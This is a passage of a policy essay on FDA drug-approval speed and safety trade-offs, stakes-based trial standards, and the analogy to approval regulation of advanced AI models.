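The FDA first replied to its critics that the country had lost only minor drugs and that the number of important new ones had been stable for 22 years. If so, the forgone benefit would be much smaller than the number of missing drugs suggests. Grabowski and colleagues found no list of important drugs that medical experts agreed on, but most academic lists showed a significant decline, as did at least one earlier FDA ranking.

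Sales figures also count against the FDA's claim. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period. For drugs introduced between 1967 and 1971, the share was 5.5%. If only minor drugs had disappeared, the share should have fallen much less than the number of new drugs, but the number fell by 67% and the share by 72%. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, though, since a drug for a rare disease can save lives without selling much.

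The FDA also argued that Americans had adequate substitutes. Wardell replied that patients respond differently to the same drug, so two drugs that each help half of all patients might between them help everyone. For example, some people with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate propranolol but could take the newer beta blockers sold in Britain.

### Disasters avoided

Gieringer listed the major drug accidents between 1950 and 1980 to see how many the FDA had prevented. The three largest by far were thalidomide; concentrated asthma inhalers, which killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere; and the anti-diarrhoea drug clioquinol, which left thousands of people in Japan disabled.

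He credits the FDA with averting only one of these three in the United States, thalidomide, and thinks that this was partly luck. Nobody applied to sell the dangerous inhaler there, and trials would probably have missed the problem because it came from overuse. Clioquinol was already on the US market, although the FDA had banned sales without a prescription in 1961. He thinks a modern review could have prevented the Japanese outbreak. He estimates that the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries over the 30 years if it had had the casualty rates of other developed countries.

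Gieringer rounds the benefit of FDA caution up to 5,000 casualties prevented per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, which is still well below his lowest estimate of deaths from delay. But his list can't include drugs that companies abandoned because they expected the FDA to reject them. It also shows that the United States learned about thalidomide from harm to patients abroad. Waiting for such evidence protects a country only if another country uses the drug first and the harm stays there. Gieringer notes that if every country had waited, the FDA might have approved thalidomide and Americans might have been the first to suffer.

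Practolol shows how hard it can be to weigh the two kinds of harm. Wardell wanted the drug for American heart patients, but Gieringer includes it in his list of accidents. Its side effects were discovered only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain, where it led to about 1,000 injury claims, 100 of them severe. Wardell knew about the side effects and still thought the drug well worth having for people at high risk of a fatal heart attack.

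### What proof of efficacy is worth

Peltzman inferred from steady sales that doctors had not been buying useless drugs. That inference holds only if doctors can judge a drug's effectiveness from experience, and Seidman doubts that they can. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, so a doctor needs a controlled trial to know whether the drug helped. Doctors also relied heavily on information from manufacturers, who made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was weaker. Gieringer, who largely agrees with Peltzman's conclusion, points out that worthless patent medicines have often sold extremely well.

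Requiring proof of efficacy can also prevent injuries. Pregnant women took a hormone called DES, and some of their daughters developed vaginal cancer almost a generation later. No ordinary safety trial would have lasted long enough to reveal this, but Gieringer says DES would have failed the efficacy test introduced in 1962. Even when a regulator can't rule out hidden dangers, it can require evidence that a drug benefits patients.

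The calculations of lives lost also depend on such proof. The estimate of timolol's benefit, 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, relies on a study that measured how many deaths the drug prevented. If companies had been free to sell beta blockers in 1974 without such studies, some might not have run them, and doctors would have had more trouble telling which drugs were useful. In a comment on Econlib, Alan Goldhammer, who worked on FDA review fees for the drug industry, says that insurers want proof before they pay and asks who would provide it without the legal requirement. Henderson expects that producers would still test their drugs voluntarily, as makers of other goods do.

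Even Wardell called the efficacy requirement "reasonable", but he objected to how the FDA applied it. The agency normally wanted two successful studies, and often wanted both done in the United States even when good foreign evidence existed. One trial across 14 clinics found that a drug reduced deaths from a brain infection from 70% to under 30%. Repeating it would have meant giving some dying patients a placebo to confirm what doctors already knew. The FDA found a way around its two-study requirement in that case.

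Gieringer would replace compulsory approval with warnings, so that patients could buy unapproved drugs if they accepted the risk. This suits heart patients, who bear the consequences of their own choice, better than it suits the mothers who took thalidomide, because their children suffered most of the harm.

### Whether the lag still exists

The United States still got new drugs later than Britain in the 1980s. *The drug lag*, which compared the two countries from 1977 to 1987, found an average lag of 1.9 years. The lag did not shrink between the first and second halves of the study's last ten years. It was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and was 2.9 years for cancer drugs. But Britain's advantage in choice of drugs had narrowed. Of the new drugs, 70 were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, whereas Wardell had found a ratio of three or four to one in Britain's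 favor.

By the 2000s, after reforms that began in 1992 had sped up review, the FDA was usually approving new drugs before European regulators did. The FDA still required proof of efficacy, so that requirement alone can't have caused the earlier lag behind Europe. But comparing countries doesn't reveal delays they share. If the United States and Europe both require five years of trials, patients in both wait five years, even though neither lags behind the other.

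### Who gets blamed

Many critics attribute the FDA's slowness to officials' fear of blame, since the victims of a bad drug are easier to see than those of a delayed one. According to *Quotations*, Milton Friedman compared the FDA's behaviour to a cat's meow, meaning that it followed from the kind of agency the FDA was and that better managers could not correct it.

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, supported this theory from experience. He said Congress had held countless hearings criticising approvals, but the agency could not find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Wardell adds the case of propranolol, which the FDA approved for chest pain in 1974, at least six years late in his view. Although the agency had 13 studies it considered well controlled, a House subcommittee accused it of breaking the law by approving the drug.

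Other evidence shows that the FDA was also under pressure to approve drugs. In 1970 it approved L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, before the usual final round of trials, after members of Congress who had the disease urged it to hurry. In 1974 eleven FDA scientists complained that their superiors harassed them when they questioned a drug but supported them when they recommended approval. Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, and reforms then cut approval times for important drugs by up to 40%.

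The delays also depended on who worked at the agency. The FDA approved no new heart or blood pressure drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that a single official who distrusted drug companies had blocked them. Approvals resumed after the agency changed its managers, even though Congress reacted coldly to the reorganisation. Blame alone is unlikely to explain the delays, because the new managers faced the same hostile hearings. The evidence is more consistent with officials responding to whichever victims can make themselves heard, while still being able to choose differently under the same pressure.

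This theory applies more directly to a government office that licenses AI than to the companies that build it. A company earns money by releasing a model, and customers complain at once when its filters block their harmless requests. The company can therefore often see who is hurt by wrongful restriction, but nobody can yet complain to it about a catastrophe that has not happened.

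## What happened when drug approval was sped up

In 1992, after years of complaints about slow approvals, the US Congress pushed the FDA to meet deadlines for its decisions on new drugs. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. Researchers have since estimated how much patients benefited from getting drugs earlier and how much they were harmed by drugs that turned out to be dangerous.

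### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay the FDA a fee for each new drug application, which had reached $573,500 by 2004. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, and in return it promised to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which may be a significant advance over existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months later. The FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence, so the law didn't oblige it to approve anything. But if it missed its targets, it risked losing the fees that paid its staff.

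Average approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 over the following decade. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, attribute only about two-thirds of this fall to the law, since approvals were already getting faster before it passed. By that estimate, the law brought the average new drug to patients six to seven months sooner.

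Grabowski and Wang point out in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety* that the law could have made drugs either more or less safe. Reviewers in a hurry might miss dangers, but a larger staff could examine each application more thoroughly in the same time. Some of the delay it removed had probably protected nobody, because an application gets no scrutiny while it waits for a free reviewer.

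### Adding up the gains and losses

The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues put a dollar value on both sides of the change. They estimated that drug companies gained about $11 billion to $13 billion from selling their drugs earlier. A patent expires on a fixed date, so each month in review leaves one less month to sell the drug without competition. They calculated the gain by subtracting the cost of making the drugs from their sales.

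Patients gained an estimated $5 billion to $19 billion, measured as what the drugs were worth to them minus what they paid. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how much of a drug's value the company captures while it holds the patent. If the company can charge each buyer nearly all that the drug is worth to them, buyers gain little from getting it earlier.

Philipson and Sun put the combined gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which is equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years if a year of life is valued at $100,000. The life-years are converted from dollars and are not a count of patients who lived longer.

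Philipson and his colleagues estimated the law's harm from the deaths linked to drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons. They attributed all of these deaths to the law, as if a slower review would have prevented every one, and arrived at a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is $5.6 billion. Their higher figure of $16.6 billion corresponds to valuing each year at about three times as much. Even with the highest loss and the lowest gain, the law's benefits exceed its harms by $1.4 billion.

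The assumption about withdrawn drugs exaggerates the harm, because the FDA had also approved dangerous drugs when its reviews were slower. Grabowski and Wang cite a study by Berndt and others in which the share of new drugs later withdrawn was about the same before and after 1992. But the estimate leaves out drugs that injured people and stayed on the market, and other researchers have focused on those.

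### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examines the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The likelihood fell steeply after the deadline. Before 1992, there was no such rush in the sixth month.

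Daniel Carpenter reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found errors in his data, and he corrected them. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data showed that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. The rate among 226 other drugs approved in that period was 5%. At that lower rate, about four of the near-deadline drugs would have had such a problem instead of about 13.

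The 2011 study of 337 drugs compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. It adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the drug's novelty and its maker's experience. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the withdrawal figure is much less certain.

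Riskier drugs may be more likely to reach the deadline because hard cases take longer to review. To check whether this explained their findings, Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and the results still supported their conclusion. They suspect the harm comes from rushing the last steps, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the warnings on the label. FDA staff had complained about this rushing in a 2003 survey by government inspectors.

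*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in a later group of 222 drugs, approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted withdrawals, new black box warnings and public safety alerts. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events of other drugs, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer. Fast reviews may look safe because easy cases finish early, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that every month taken off a review makes drugs more dangerous. A regulator could avoid some of the rush before deadlines by hiring more reviewers or allowing short extensions for drugs with unresolved safety questions.

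### Adverse reactions after faster reviews

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) examined the speed of the whole review, using reports that doctors and patients had sent to the FDA about 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. In their first two years on the market, these drugs had 96,751 reports of serious reactions, including 17,797 deaths. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths, after adjusting for how many people took each drug, how novel it was and how ill its patients were, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US health agency AHRQ.

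Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports for 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions, except in one version of their analysis. In that version, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year, a 10% increase on the average of 12 and close to Olson's estimate. The link disappeared when they measured review time on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to a few extremely long reviews, and when they looked only at drugs submitted after the law took effect. Given both studies, a moderate increase in harm is possible but unproven.

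Other features of the drugs mattered more. A priority drug had about 57 more serious reports a year than a comparable standard drug, and the average for all drugs was 60. The FDA often knew about these dangers in advance. In 1998 it approved Herceptin, a breast cancer drug, in under five months, with a black box warning that it could cause heart failure. The FDA therefore knowingly accepted some of the extra harm in exchange for a better treatment.

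Grabowski and Wang also found that a drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions there annually. Americans lost some of this protection once the FDA became faster than its European counterparts. The protection had depended on patients abroad facing the risks first, as they did with thalidomide.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

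A drug can cause thousands of injuries and still save more people than it hurts. Carpenter, Olson and Downing counted only the harm, and Carpenter and colleagues say the deadlines may still have done more good than damage. Philipson and colleagues counted both benefit and harm, but their count of harm included only drugs that companies withdrew. Only three of the 123 safety events in Downing's sample were withdrawals, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*. The other 120 were warnings and alerts about drugs that stayed on sale. Philipson's supposed upper limit on harm omits such drugs, so it is not a true limit.

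Olson's results allow a rough check on how much this matters. If the law shortened the review of all 310 drugs in her sample by about 6.7 months, her estimate implies that the faster reviews caused roughly 1,200 of the 17,797 reported deaths. If each victim lost 10 years of life, the loss would be 12,000 life-years, far below the estimated gain of at least 180,000. But many reactions go unreported. If doctors reported only one death in ten, the loss would be 120,000 life-years, still below the gain but much closer to it.

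Neither number is precise, since a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death. Carpenter and colleagues link each safety withdrawal to 29,741 additional reports of death, an estimate they call only suggestive. It looks much too high, even allowing for the longer period it covers, because all of Olson's drugs together had fewer death reports in their first two years. The evidence suggests that the 1992 law did more good than harm, but less certainly than the original welfare estimate implies.

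### Approval on provisional evidence

The user-fee law made reviews faster without lowering the standard of proof, but another reform did lower it. Under pressure from AIDS activists, the FDA began making exceptions for deadly diseases in the 1980s, and in 1992 it created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions with no good alternative. A company can win this approval by showing that a drug improves a surrogate marker, an early sign that probably predicts a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug can be approved because it slows the growth of tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The FDA then requires further trials to confirm the benefit while the drug is on sale.

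Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, followed all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, 33 had moved to ordinary approval and 11 had left the market. The other eight still had only accelerated approval, at least four years after patients began taking them.

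On paper, 63% of the drugs succeeded, but the share that helps patients may be lower, because the FDA sometimes grants ordinary approval without proof that a drug lengthens or improves life. Only one of the 11 drugs that left the market did so for safety reasons. When a drug fails for lack of benefit, the main harm is that patients spend money and put up with side effects for nothing, and may miss a treatment that works.

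The FDA can also be slow to remove a drug after the confirmatory trial fails. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. A larger trial had found no benefit by 2019, but the manufacturer contested the result and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. Provisional approval is harder to withdraw once a drug is on sale, because its maker has revenue to defend and some patients and doctors believe that it works.

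Provisional approval also means that some side effects are discovered in ordinary patients rather than in trials. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of the 52 cancer drugs, in most cases by adding a warning to the label. In Downing's broader sample, drugs with accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. The extra risk may be worth taking for someone with an untreatable cancer, but it would not be for a healthy person taking a drug to prevent a mild illness.

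### Faster approval of generic drugs

Loosening a safeguard carries much less risk when people already know the product well. A generic drug is a copy of one whose patent has expired, and by then patients have taken the original for years. The FDA must still approve each copy, mainly to check that the company can make it properly. In 2015 thousands of applications were waiting, and the median approval took 42 months.

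Congress introduced user fees for generics in 2012, hoping to repeat the success of 1992. But as Mulligan shows, the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 over the next three years. In 2017, a new FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and a new law gave priority to drugs with few competing manufacturers. Approvals rose from 54 a month in the previous two years to 73 a month under Gottlieb. Retail drug prices, which had risen 3.7% faster than other prices over those two years, fell by 1.5% relative to them. A drop in enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, may explain part of the fall in prices.

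Generics are much cheaper when more than one is on the market. An FDA analysis found that a single generic sold for 6% less than the branded drug, but the discount was 48% with two generics and 56% with three. Cheaper copies also make it less profitable to invent drugs. In Mulligan's model, society loses slightly when the first generic arrives, because the lost innovation outweighs the small benefit of one more seller. Each later competitor brings a net gain, which is largest for the second and third.

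Mulligan estimates that the extra generics approved between 2012 and 2020 brought a net benefit of about 1% of what each drug earned while under patent. This is probably smaller than the loss Peltzman attributed to the 1962 law. The estimate also assumes that patents were already the best possible length, which lets the model put a value on lost innovation. Even so, the case for loosening is stronger for generics than for new drugs, because the rule gave patients little protection in exchange for higher prices.

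### The COVID-19 vaccines

The biggest gains from speed came in 2020, with the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna had a design for its vaccine on 13 January and injected the first volunteer on 16 March. Many experts expected approval to take at least 12 to 18 months. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, after controlled trials showed that both worked.

Much of the speed came from taking financial risks instead of medical ones. A $20 billion government programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid for research and ordered doses in advance, so companies could build up production during the trials. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost money on useless doses, but nobody outside the trials would have received them. By the end of December, manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses in the United States.

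Mulligan calculates what another six months of delay would have cost the country. His simpler method counts only deaths. At 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90% of them would save 225,000 people in six months. He values each of these lives at $2.1 million, well below the usual figure of about $10 million, because most victims were old or already ill. The delay would therefore have cost about $470 billion.

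His other method adds what people gave up to avoid infection. He puts the cost of closing all non-essential activities for six months at $4.3 trillion, with private production down by about 25%. If a vaccine raised production by 5%, six months of delay would cost about $850 billion in lost activity. If the vaccine also halved deaths, the delay would cost another $260 billion, for a total of $1.1 trillion. His totals range from $680 billion to just over $2 trillion, depending on these two assumptions.

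Mulligan's calculation shows that in a pandemic a few weeks of unnecessary paperwork can cost more than the whole gain from the 1992 law. At his central estimate of $1.1 trillion, each week of delay costs over $40 billion. The total could be well off, because the assumptions about production are guesses. The calculation also doesn't show that the FDA should have approved the vaccines six months earlier. In June 2020 nobody yet knew whether they worked, and the 90% figure in Mulligan's estimate comes from the trials that a June approval would have skipped.

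### What people use while they wait

When a regulator holds back a product, people often turn to substitutes that no regulator has tested. Mulligan argues that a fair account of delay has to include the harm from these substitutes. During the pandemic, schools closed and replaced in-person lessons with hybrid or online teaching, without having to prove that this was safe or effective. One study he cites found that maths results fell by 14 percentage points, and that full in-person teaching would have prevented about 10 points of that fall. One in five adults skipped or delayed medical care for serious problems to avoid infection. The FDA also held up early COVID-19 tests, while anyone could buy a thermometer, which detects the disease much less reliably.

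Delay at the FDA explains only part of the harm from school closures. Most American schools closed on the day Moderna injected its first volunteer, so no approval process could have prevented the first closures. Faster approval might have helped more the following winter, when many districts were waiting for teachers to get vaccinated before reopening.

Mulligan's other example is a restriction on a drug that people were already using. In 2010 the FDA backed replacing OxyContin, a prescription opioid, with a version that was harder to crush and misuse. Several studies concluded that many users then switched to heroin and later to illegal fentanyl, which is far more dangerous. Mulligan says the rise in fentanyl deaths far exceeded any fall in OxyContin deaths, though he accepts that changes in policing and technology also helped the illegal market grow. A safeguard can look effective when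 officials count only the harm from the restricted product, yet still leave people worse off.

### Finding and stopping mistakes

Even a slow review can't catch every dangerous drug. Trials usually include a few thousand people, so they tend to miss reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. If a drug kills 1 in 10,000 users, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one such death. Once a million people have taken it, about 100 will have died from it. Reviewing the same trial results for longer would not reveal the problem, but a good system for collecting doctors' reports might.

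The 1992 law at first did little to build such a system. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the FDA could not spend the early fees on monitoring drugs after approval, even as more of them reached the market. The National Academies later found that the agency's growth had mostly gone into shortening reviews, and warned that limited resources could delay the detection of risks. In Downing's sample, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Active monitoring seems to help. When the FDA required the confirming studies for a cancer drug to include safety analysis, it later took safety action in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 24 of 39 for the other drugs.

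A regulator also needs the power to act on what it finds, but it can sometimes add a warning instead of withdrawing the drug. Grabowski and Wang looked at 11 drugs, mostly for high blood pressure, whose black box warnings concerned only pregnant women. These drugs had fewer reports of serious adverse events than comparable drugs without a warning, plausibly because pregnant women switched to alternatives and everyone else could take the drugs safely. When a warning isn't enough, withdrawing the drug stops further harm, but it can come late. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks.

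Whether faster approval is worthwhile depends largely on how long it takes to find a dangerous drug. Philipson and his colleagues estimated that withdrawn drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000 life-years, while the law saved at least 180,000. If those drugs had stayed on the market long enough to do a little over three times as much damage, the high estimate of the loss would have exceeded the low estimate of the gain. They were withdrawn sooner because a dangerous drug injures its users one at a time, so doctors can report the first injuries before most patients have taken it.

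## Setting the standard of proof by the stakes, in drugs and in AI

The reforms of the 1990s sped up the FDA's reviews and, for some serious diseases, let companies rely on early signs of benefit. They did not change how sure the agency normally wants to be that a good trial result isn't due to chance. Companies design trials around the same 2.5% limit on false positives whether the drug treats mild anaemia or pancreatic cancer, which kills about 99% of patients within five years once it has spread. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, medicine took such limits from manufacturing, where inspectors used them to check the quality of goods. Scrapping a sound batch wastes money, but rejecting an effective drug for a fatal disease can lead to deaths. The two researchers therefore calculated which limit would do the least harm for each disease.

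### Finding the least harmful limit

Montazerhodjat and Lo first score the harm that each mistake does to one patient, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). For rejecting a drug that works, they use the severity of the disease. They add up the deaths and the years lived with disability that the disease caused in the United States in 2010, and divide by the number of people who had it or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For approving a useless drug with side effects, they apply the same calculation to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general. The result is 0.07, which they use for every disease.

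They then assume that, before the trial starts, the drug has a 50% chance of being effective. They also count the harm that the trial does. If the drug is useless, everyone in the treatment group suffers its side effects for nothing. If it works, each extra participant delays approval for all patients, and they assume that this delay does one 25,000th of the harm that rejecting the drug would do. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group therefore loses 4% of the drug's potential benefit.

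The expected harm is

*p*₀(*Nc*₁α + *nc*₁) + *p*₁(*Nc*₂β + *n*γ*Nc*₂)

where

- *p*₀ is the probability that the drug is useless and has side effects, and *p*₁ is the probability that it works;
- *N* is the number of people with the disease, and *n* is the number of patients in each of the trial's two groups;
- *c*₁ is the harm to one patient from a useless drug, and *c*₂ is the harm to one patient from going without an effective one;
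- α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that an effective drug fails it;
- γ is the cost of delay per participant, here 1/25,000.

A trial produces a score, which is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the typical size of a chance difference. If the drug is useless, scores scatter around zero. If it works, they scatter around a higher value, *s*, which grows with the square root of *n*. The regulator approves the drug if its score beats a pass mark, λ. Raising the pass mark lowers α but raises β. For a trial of a given size, the least harmful pass mark is

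λ = *s*/2 − ln(*p*₁*c*₂ / *p*₀*c*₁) / *s*

If the two mistakes are equally harmful and both kinds of drug are equally likely, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between 0 and *s*. The worse the disease is compared with the side effects, the lower the pass mark. In the best trial for pancreatic cancer, *s* is 2.83 and *c*₂ is about ten times *c*₁, so the pass mark is about 1.42 − 0.82, or 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. Finally, Montazerhodjat and Lo search for the trial size that minimizes total expected harm.

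This is the break-even formula in another form. A regulator who follows the rule approves a drug whenever the probability that it is useless, given the trial results, is below *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). That threshold is about 91% for pancreatic cancer and about 40% for prostate cancer.

### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

The table gives the results for some of the 25 leading causes of death that Montazerhodjat and Lo studied.

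| Disease | Severity | US patients | Best trial size (per group) | Best false-positive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 290,000 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 8.9 million | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 1.2 million | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 2,387 | 1.3% |
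| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% limit is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. A later version that Montazerhodjat and Lo published with Leah Isakov in 2019 gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Critics of the FDA tend to stress the first group. A commentary published by FEE, a free-market think tank, calls the agency "often dramatically too conservative" and describes the errors in the other direction as much smaller. Those errors are smaller in percentage points, but they affect far more people. The five diseases for which the limit is too lax, which include diabetes, chronic lung disease and breast cancer, account for about three-quarters of all the cases on the list.

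The results also suggest that ordinary trials are too small. A standard trial with a 2.5% limit and an 80% chance of approving an effective drug needs about 1,005 patients per group under the same assumptions. The best trial for a prostate cancer drug has more than twice as many, and a 98% chance of approving an effective drug.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from the usual limits to the relative harm of the two mistakes. A trial with a 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug and an 85% chance of approving an effective one is best only if a wrongful approval harms each patient four times as much as a wrongful rejection. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* gets the same ratio more simply, by comparing the usual 20% cap on missed effects with the common 5% cap on false ones. Few people with pancreatic cancer would agree that a wrongful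 approval is four times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

### How far to trust the numbers

The gap between diseases comes almost entirely from the ratio of *c*₂ to *c*₁, and both numbers are rough estimates. The 0.07 for side effects is an average over all of medicine, and cancer drugs are often much harsher. If a useless pancreatic cancer drug did twice the assumed harm, the best limit would fall from 27.9% to about 13%, and the trial would be somewhat larger.

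The figure for *c*₂ is probably the weaker of the two. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the whole severity of the disease, as if every effective drug were a cure, but they design their trials to detect a small improvement, one-eighth of the normal variation between patients. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best limit would be about 3.6%, close to the usual one. So their method is a good argument for adjusting the standard to the stakes, but a much weaker one for approving more than a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer.

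The best limit also depends on the starting probability that the drug works. If that probability is 60% instead of 50% for a pancreatic cancer drug, the best limit jumps to 51.2%. The pass mark is then slightly below zero, so a drug could win approval even if patients taking it did a little worse than those on a placebo.

Average severity scores also hide differences among patients with the same disease. The low score for prostate cancer covers both men whose tumours respond to treatment and men who are dying. In the same data, the terminal phase of any cancer without medication has a severity of 0.519, which would justify a limit well above 10%.

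### The FDA's draft guidance of 2026

The FDA has begun to accommodate this way of thinking. Its draft guide for companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), covers trials in which researchers start from a stated probability, called a prior, and update it with the results. An informative prior draws on evidence from outside the trial, such as earlier studies of the same drug.

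A false-positive limit caps the share of useless drugs that are approved, but most patients want to know what share of approved drugs are useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, with a 2.5% false-positive limit and an 80% chance of approving an effective drug. About 80 effective drugs and 22 useless ones will be approved, so more than a fifth of the approved drugs are useless. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, the share would be 3%.

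The draft allows a company to define success as a high enough probability, after the trial, that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. If the prior contains no outside information, the company would normally still set the required probability so that the false-positive rate stays at 2.5%. With an informative prior, it can agree with the FDA to drop this requirement. If the results show a 98% probability that the drug works, the FDA can judge directly whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is small enough for the disease. The draft also allows a company to choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm of both approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one, which is essentially Montazerhodjat and Lo's proposal.

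The FDA had already accepted informative priors in some cases. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from returning, after an analysis that combined the main trial with an earlier, smaller one. Its reviewers have also used adult results to support diabetes drugs for children, after concluding that the disease works similarly in both.

Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek largely welcome the change in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (JAMA, March 2026), calling it "a major break from the past". They argue that a false-positive rate is calculated by assuming the drug has no effect, so it may no longer be a meaningful guide to a trial's design when earlier evidence already suggests that the drug has an effect.

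They worry most that companies will slip in optimistic assumptions by choosing a favourable prior. They suggest that companies state the prior clearly and let readers see how much it affects the result. They also note that the draft is less concrete about what should count as success, which leaves the FDA to decide case by case. That flexibility has risks, and they cite a survey of 912 applications in which the FDA did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and sometimes reversed a decision by reinterpreting the same evidence.

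The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft in June. The guidance lets a company argue for a looser standard of proof for deadlier diseases but does not set one.

### Raising the stakes

Some US officials want to regulate AI like drugs. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said developers should release future models only after the models are "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed the following month was weaker. It lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if developers volunteer, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

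*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a government veto, and the order falls short on both counts. Under approval regulation, companies have an incentive to test more thoroughly than they otherwise would, because a regulator usually wants more proof than a company would need to convince itself.

A regulator with a veto over AI would need a threshold for approval, and Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula shows how that threshold should change with the stakes. In the table, their pancreatic cancer trial stays at its original size and only the harm of a wrongful approval increases.

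| Harm of wrongful approval | Pass mark | Chance that a useless, harmful drug passes | Chance that an effective drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 0.59 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| 10 times as great | 1.40 | 8.1% | 92.4% |
| 100 times | 2.21 | 1.3% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 times | 3.03 | 0.12% | 42.3% |
| 1 million times | 5.46 | 1 in 43 million | 0.4% |

Each tenfold increase in harm raises the pass mark by about 0.81. At a million times the harm, the trial rejects nearly every drug, good or bad. But with about 5,000 patients per group instead of 1,027, the regulator could apply the right pass mark for that harm and still approve 90% of effective drugs. Very high stakes need not prevent approval, because evidence from independent patients accumulates quickly.

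Setting the standard of proof by the stakes works only if the regulator knows how large the harm could be. If the possible loss is infinite, no standard is high enough and more evidence doesn't help. Disagreement about the size of a finite loss causes nearly as much trouble. In the example where loosening a safeguard would save 600,000 lives, a regulator who counts the 8 billion people alive today should tolerate an added risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 13,000. One who also counts the 10²³ people who might someday live around other stars should tolerate only about 1 in 170 quadrillion. No safety test could establish that a risk was so small, so the second regulator would always refuse to loosen the safeguard.

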